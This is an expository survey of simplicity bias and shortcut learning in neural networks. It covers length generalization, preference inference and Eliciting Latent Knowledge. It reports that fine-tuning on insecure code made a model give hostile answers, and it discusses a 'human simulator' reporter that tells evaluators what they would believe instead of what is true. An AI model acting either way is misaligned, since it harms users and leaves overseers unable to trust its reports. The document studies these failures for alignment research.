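Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small dataset, offers a test in which the simpler solution differs from the one the examples seem to teach. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about a fifth of the time. The narrow rule "write insecure code" would have fitted the training data just as well as a broader rule that also produces such answers.

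Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, asked why models learn the broader rule instead of the narrow one. They showed that a model can learn the narrow rule, such as giving bad advice only about medicine, if training also penalises changes to its answers on other subjects. For weight changes of the same norm, the broad solution reached a lower training loss than the narrow one, and random disturbances of the weights raised its loss less. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution drifted towards the broad one.

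"Give bad advice" is a short rule for a model that has already learned the notion of bad advice from its original training data, and the narrow rule is longer because it adds a condition about the subject. Without that prior learning, the general rule would hardly be short, since it would have to define bad advice. Description length here is therefore relative to what the pretrained model has already learned. The norm of the weight change is only a proxy for that length, and norms and code lengths disagreed badly in the small networks of Abudy and colleagues. Stability is a somewhat better proxy, because weights that tolerate disturbance need fewer digits to specify. Both measures favoured the general solution, as did unconstrained training.

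## When the simplest fitting rule is the wrong one

The general rule that fine-tuned models easily learn may not be the one their developers wanted. We can work out exactly when a learner that always picks the shortest fitting rule will pick the wrong one.

### Rules that are too short

Yang and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the target on every training input and has a shorter description than the target. If a shortcut exists, a learner that picks the shortest fitting function can't return the target. The shortcut is a different function, so it must be wrong on at least one input outside the training set.

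Suppose the target accepts exactly the strings made of a run of 0s followed by an equally long run of 1s, and the learner sees all 31 strings of up to four symbols, including the empty one. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. A list of those two strings can take fewer bits than a program that compares the lengths of two runs, but the list rejects 000111 and every longer string that qualifies. The Occam bound doesn't rule this out, because it limits error only on further draws from the short strings.

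Longer training strings would remove this shortcut. For strings of up to 20 symbols, the list has ten entries and 110 symbols. For strings of up to 200 symbols, it has 100 entries and 10,100 symbols, while the program that compares runs stays the same length.

Other shortcuts keep fitting the data however many similar examples are added. In another of Yang and colleagues' examples, the positive cases are rings with two marked points opposite each other, and the negative cases are pairs of separate rings with one marked point on each. The rule "the marked points are connected" fits all of these examples, whatever the size of the rings, and is simpler than measuring the distance between the points. It fails on a ring where the points are close together.

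### Answers that depend on irrelevant text

A language model that solves a problem step by step normally reads everything written so far, including work on parts that no longer matter. A recursive model solves each subproblem in a fresh context, using the same weights, and returns only the answer. Yang and colleagues ask how this restriction affects which rule a learner picks.

Let Π(x) be the relevant part of a text x, so that the correct next step depends only on Π(x). Extracting the relevant part twice changes nothing: Π(Π(x)) = Π(x). Now suppose that a learner reading the full text finds a rule f that fits the training data and is shorter than every fitting rule based on Π(x) alone. The theorem states that f's answers must depend on irrelevant text. The proof is by contradiction:

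1. Suppose that, for every training text x, f gives the same answer to Π(x) on its own as it gives to x.
2. Since f is right on every x, it is also right on every Π(x).
3. So f is itself a fitting rule for the relevant parts alone.
4. But f is shorter than every such rule, which is impossible.

For at least one training text, f must therefore be right on the full text and wrong on the relevant part alone. f can fail even on a familiar subproblem when its usual surrounding text is missing.

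Restricting what a learner can read changes the ranking of rules by excluding those that use the hidden text and by saving the bits needed to locate the relevant part. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the correct rule takes 1 bit when the learner sees only the relevant part, but 3 bits when it must also find that part in the full text. A wrong rule that uses the surrounding text takes 2 bits, so the full-text learner picks it, while the restricted learner picks the correct rule. The theorem's condition doesn't hold here, since the wrong rule's 2 bits are more than the 1 bit for the correct rule on the relevant part alone. A full-text learner can therefore go wrong in more cases than the theorem covers.

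### Recursive and full-text learners

To test this, Yang and colleagues trained six-layer transformers to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), with arithmetic modulo 10. The recursive learner and the full-text learner trained on the same expressions and worked solutions, but the recursive learner saw only the subproblem it was working on. In one experiment, the training solutions were at most 595 tokens long. The table shows how often the final answer was right.

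| Solution length, relative to the training limit | Recursive | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 95.7% | 6.2% |
| More than 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Below the limit, neither is better than the other. This is consistent with another theorem by Yang and colleagues, which states that a full-text transformer can imitate a recursive one with only a constant factor more weights.

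The collapse above the limit is weaker evidence for shortcuts than it looks. Both transformers learned a separate set of numbers for each position in their context, and the full-text learner had no training on positions far beyond the limit, which alone could ruin its answers. The recursive learner had the same problem to a lesser degree. Its longest training context was 115 tokens, and when Yang and colleagues excluded test problems that needed a longer context, its score in the last row rose from 76.4 to 85.0 per cent.

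A second set of experiments avoids most of this difficulty by using a shortcut that gives the right answer in training but not in the test. In one case, the answer is z⁴ + y modulo 10, where z is the result of a deeply nested subproblem. During training, y always has the value that makes the answer equal to z. If z is 3, for example, then z⁴ is 81, or 1 modulo 10, and y is 2. The full-text learner can copy z from the earlier working, whereas the recursive learner is given only z⁴ and y at the last step. When y took new values in the test, the full-text learner's accuracy fell from 100 to 7.0 per cent, and 92.7 per cent of its answers were copies of z. The recursive learner scored 87.3 per cent. Across six such constructions, the full-text learner scored between 0.3 and 14.7 per cent and the recursive learner between 86.0 and 99.7.

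The restriction requires somebody to know which text is relevant and to mark where each subproblem begins and ends. If the target depends on hidden text, no permitted rule can compute it. The guarantee covers only familiar subproblems, though their surroundings may be new. Hiding text also fails if the remaining text reveals the same shortcut. Yang and colleagues excluded designs in which the last step contained a one-to-one code for z, because the recursive learner could learn to copy it too.

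Another option is to add data, though this too requires knowing which parts are relevant. If the training set also contains every relevant part on its own, any rule that fits has to get those parts right, so the theorem's condition can no longer hold.

### Simple features in images and tables

Researchers had seen networks prefer simple features well before these experiments. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) stacked handwritten digits on photographs, always pairing a 0 with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks learned to classify these images perfectly from the digit alone. Randomly swapping the photographs did not change their answers, although one of the networks reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on only the photographs.

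Using the digit was reasonable on that data, since it was also the more reliable clue. In another test, the simpler feature was less reliable. One input separated the two classes with a single threshold but predicted the class correctly only 95 per cent of the time. Each of the others always predicted it correctly but needed six thresholds, because the classes alternated along it. The networks relied entirely on the noisy input and scored about 95 per cent on new data from the same distribution, compared with 100 per cent without that input.

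With enough examples, the MDL rule would favour a better input over the noisy one. The noisy input carries no information about the class in a tenth of the examples, so recording those labels takes about 1,000 bits for every 10,000 examples. Describing five more thresholds takes far fewer bits. The networks' preference in this test therefore comes from what gradient descent learns easily, not from minimising total description length.

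A preference for simple functions can also do harm when the data contain no obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that a network may do worse on one group of examples just because that group is more complex for the network, even if the data are balanced.

The best degree of simplicity bias depends on the task. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) let training choose the activation function as well as the weights. For image classification, the learned activations were almost identical to the ReLU and a smooth relative of it, so the usual bias was close to the best available. On several other tasks, including some with tabular data, the learned activations favoured more complex outputs and did better. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) distinguishes even between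 image tasks in how useful the bias is.

### Where the simplest function extrapolates correctly

A measure of simplicity predicts quite precisely what a network will do on some inputs that training leaves out. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied functions of inputs that are each 1 or −1. Any such function is a sum of products of inputs with coefficients, and the degree of a product is the number of inputs in it. Of two functions that fit the training data, the simpler is the one with the smaller sum of squared coefficients at the highest degree, with ties broken at the next degree down. The simplest function that fits is called the minimum-degree interpolator, and it is always unique.

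Abbe and colleagues proved that training leads to the minimum-degree interpolator in three simple kinds of model, and found that transformers which read the whole input at once also tend towards it. Very large learning rates and some other architectures weaken this tendency. The table shows the minimum-degree interpolator in four cases.

| Always true in training | Target | Minimum-degree interpolator |
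|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | x2 + x3x4 | the target |
| x1 = x2 | x1 + x2 | the target |
| x1 = 1 | x1x2 + x1x3x4 | x2 + x3x4 |
| x1 and x2 are not both −1 | majority of x1, x2, x3 | (x1 + x2 + 2x3 − x1x3 − x2x3)/2 |

In the first two rows, the network would extrapolate perfectly. In the second, 2x1 also fits, but its squared coefficient is 4, while the squared coefficients of x1 + x2 add up to 2. In the last row, the function agrees with the majority on every combination that occurs in training. But if the first two voters vote −1 and the third votes 1, the function gives 1, even though the majority voted −1.

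The same preference explains a failure on larger inputs. Suppose the target is the product of d inputs, each 1 or −1, and the training examples contain at most one −1 each. The degree-one polynomial x1 + … + xd − (d − 1) fits all of them, but with two −1s it gives −3 instead of 1. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves a related result, that when some inputs never vary in training, the minimum-degree interpolator ignores them and so must fail whenever the target depends on them.

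This kind of simplicity therefore predicts how the network behaves in all these cases, but the network is correct only where the target is itself the minimum-degree interpolator. Other knowledge can make up for missing data. If the learner knows that reversing every vote reverses the outcome, it can infer the outcomes of the two missing voting patterns from two it has seen. Abbe and colleagues reduced the bias in some cases by adding a penalty that favours such symmetries.

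For programs that handle inputs of any length, the shortest fitting rule is eventually right. If the target has k bits, at most 2^k functions are as short or shorter, and each wrong one differs from the target on some string. Because there are finitely many, there is a length N such that every wrong one differs from the target on some string of at most N symbols. A learner that has seen every string up to that length and takes the shortest fitting program therefore computes the target at every length. In the example of equal runs, four symbols were too few.

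The required training length, N, may be enormous. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) gives computable bounds on N for one-layer programs and a restricted set of two-layer programs in C-RASP, a small counting-based language that theorists use to describe what transformers can compute. For the whole language, *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no computable bound exists, because N grows faster than any computable function. For a fragment that matches transformers with fixed-precision numbers, N grows exponentially. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) finds that the number of examples needed is exponential in the size of the smallest expression for the task. A transformer is therefore much more likely to learn a target that has a short program, though a modest increase in program size can make the required training impractical.

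*Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) describes a close link, in theory and in experiments, between whether a task has a C-RASP program and whether transformers handle inputs longer than those they were trained on. The theory assumes an idealised learner. As *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains, it concerns a sequence of transformers that are trained on longer and longer inputs and converge on one algorithm, which may not happen in real training.

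### Splitting behaviour into goals and planning

Longer strings can expose a wrong program, but some ambiguities remain even when the learner has seen all the possible data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study a machine that infers what a person wants by watching them. They assume it already knows the person's policy π, meaning what the person does in every situation. The machine has to split π into a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. A split fits if p(R) = π.

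Without further assumptions, every reward function fits, because some planner produces π whatever the reward. Suppose someone eats biscuits every evening while trying to lose weight. A reasonable split is a wish to lose weight combined with weak self-control. Three degenerate splits fit equally well:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Choose the action with the highest immediate reward |
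| 0 for everything | Produce the person's behaviour, whatever the reward |
| −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Choose the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a simplicity prior favours these degenerate splits, though one would expect it to exclude them. Running p on R gives the behaviour π, so K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c for any split that fits. A short program can construct each degenerate split from π, so the split's complexity is at most K(π) + c. Every degenerate split is therefore within 2c bits of the simplest split that fits. The constant depends on the language, and one could design a language in which the reasonable split has a one-bit codeword. But c is small in any language where operations such as "choose the highest" are short.

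Simplicity rejects the reasonable split outright only if that split is also longer than this minimum, and the argument for this is less rigorous. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a full account of someone's irrationality contains a lot of detail, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what the person will pay for chocolate, and how much smaller the change is for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and even with the order in which questions are asked. Behaviour alone doesn't settle these matters, so an account that does needs extra bits. They call this a conjecture, and it seems plausible.

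Simplicity doesn't single out the reasonable split between a person's goal and weaknesses, even if the person really does have a simple goal and one simple weakness, and the shortest program for their behaviour contains both. The degenerate splits can use that same program to specify what the person does, so their description lengths are within a constant of the true split's.

Reversing signs causes a similar problem. Let −p be the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then −p applied to −R also gives π, but this split credits the person with the opposite goals. Its description needs only two extra negations. If these take ten bits, a prior of 2^(−K) would still favour the original by about a thousand to one, but the theorem doesn't establish which description is shorter. The reversed version could be shorter in a language whose basic operation is minimisation.

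People do infer one another's goals, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to do this, people must share assumptions about what counts as a likely goal or a nearly rational plan, which they can't have learned from behaviour alone. They propose building a small set of such assumptions into the learner. For a learner that has read what people write about their motives, the reasonable split would probably be much shorter to describe than for a learner starting from nothing, though the degenerate splits would still be short too.

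### What a model knows and what people would believe

Finding out what an AI system knows raises the same difficulty, though here a simplicity penalty might give the right result. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a vault that protects a diamond. One network, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show. A second, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer.

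Two very different reporters would pass this training. One, the direct translator, translates the predictor's representation of the diamond into human terms. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person watching the video would conclude. Their answers differ in the case that matters most, when a thief tampers with the camera so well that nobody could notice.

Christiano and colleagues first give a reason to expect a complexity penalty to favour the translator. The simulator has to contain a full model of how people reason about the scene, while the translator only needs to map each human concept to something in the predictor. A reporter that answers questions only about diamonds would need very few of these mappings.

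Their counterexample is a much larger predictor. The simulator's length depends only on the human model of the world, but the translator gets longer as the predictor's concepts become less like human ones, for instance if the predictor represents the room as atoms or fields instead of objects. Once the predictor is large enough, the simulator is the shorter of the two, which makes it a shortcut in Yang and colleagues' sense.

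How soon that would happen is unclear. If the predictor uses the fact that the diamond is gone, that fact must affect its computation somewhere, which may limit how long the translator has to be. The simulator might also have to be longer if the people who label the training data have AI tools to help them. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in every possible case, so a counterexample only has to be conceivable, and this one doesn't show that a complexity penalty would usually fail.

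Mistakes in the training answers put the translator at a further disadvantage, because the simulator predicts them and the translator doesn't. Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 answers are wrong. Recording which ones takes about 808 bits, so the MDL rule selects the translator only if it is more than 808 bits shorter than a simulator that matches every training answer, mistakes included. A learner that permits no exceptions rules out the translator altogether.

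Christiano and colleagues consider several other penalties:

- A penalty on computing time favours the translator if it can reuse the predictor's work while the simulator has to reason through the human model for each question. It fails if the reasoning needed in training is easy. They regard this as one of the more hopeful options.
- A penalty on reading the predictor's later results makes it costly to use the predicted video, much as the recursive model hides irrelevant text. But if the thief fixes the camera before stealing anything, what people will believe is settled before the theft is.
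- A penalty on inconsistent answers across many cases may expose a simulator, unless it can cheaply work out how to look consistent.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since the translator can distinguish situations that look alike on camera. A simulator can get around this by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations consistent with the video.

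Training needs some preference beyond good answers to rule out a system that simulates its evaluator. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) proves that if training is indifferent between equally capable systems, it may produce such a simulator, even if the evaluator made no mistakes in training. The theorem requires only that the evaluator would be wrong in some situation outside training. It does not settle whether penalizing complexity would help, because a learner with such a penalty is not indifferent.

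Modest evidence from real models suggests that the translator may be short. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites findings that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that a single direction in a model's internal values can separate true statements from false ones. A direction takes less to describe than a model of human judgement. But if researchers check it only on statements whose truth people already know, they can't tell whether it tracks what is true or what people believe.

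*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes telling the model during training how well informed its evaluator is, across a range of evaluators, and then, in use, asking for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. This encourages the model to represent the difference between what is true and what looks true to an evaluator. But none of the evaluators in training is ideal, so a rule that fits all of them may still give wrong answers when the model is asked to satisfy an ideal one.
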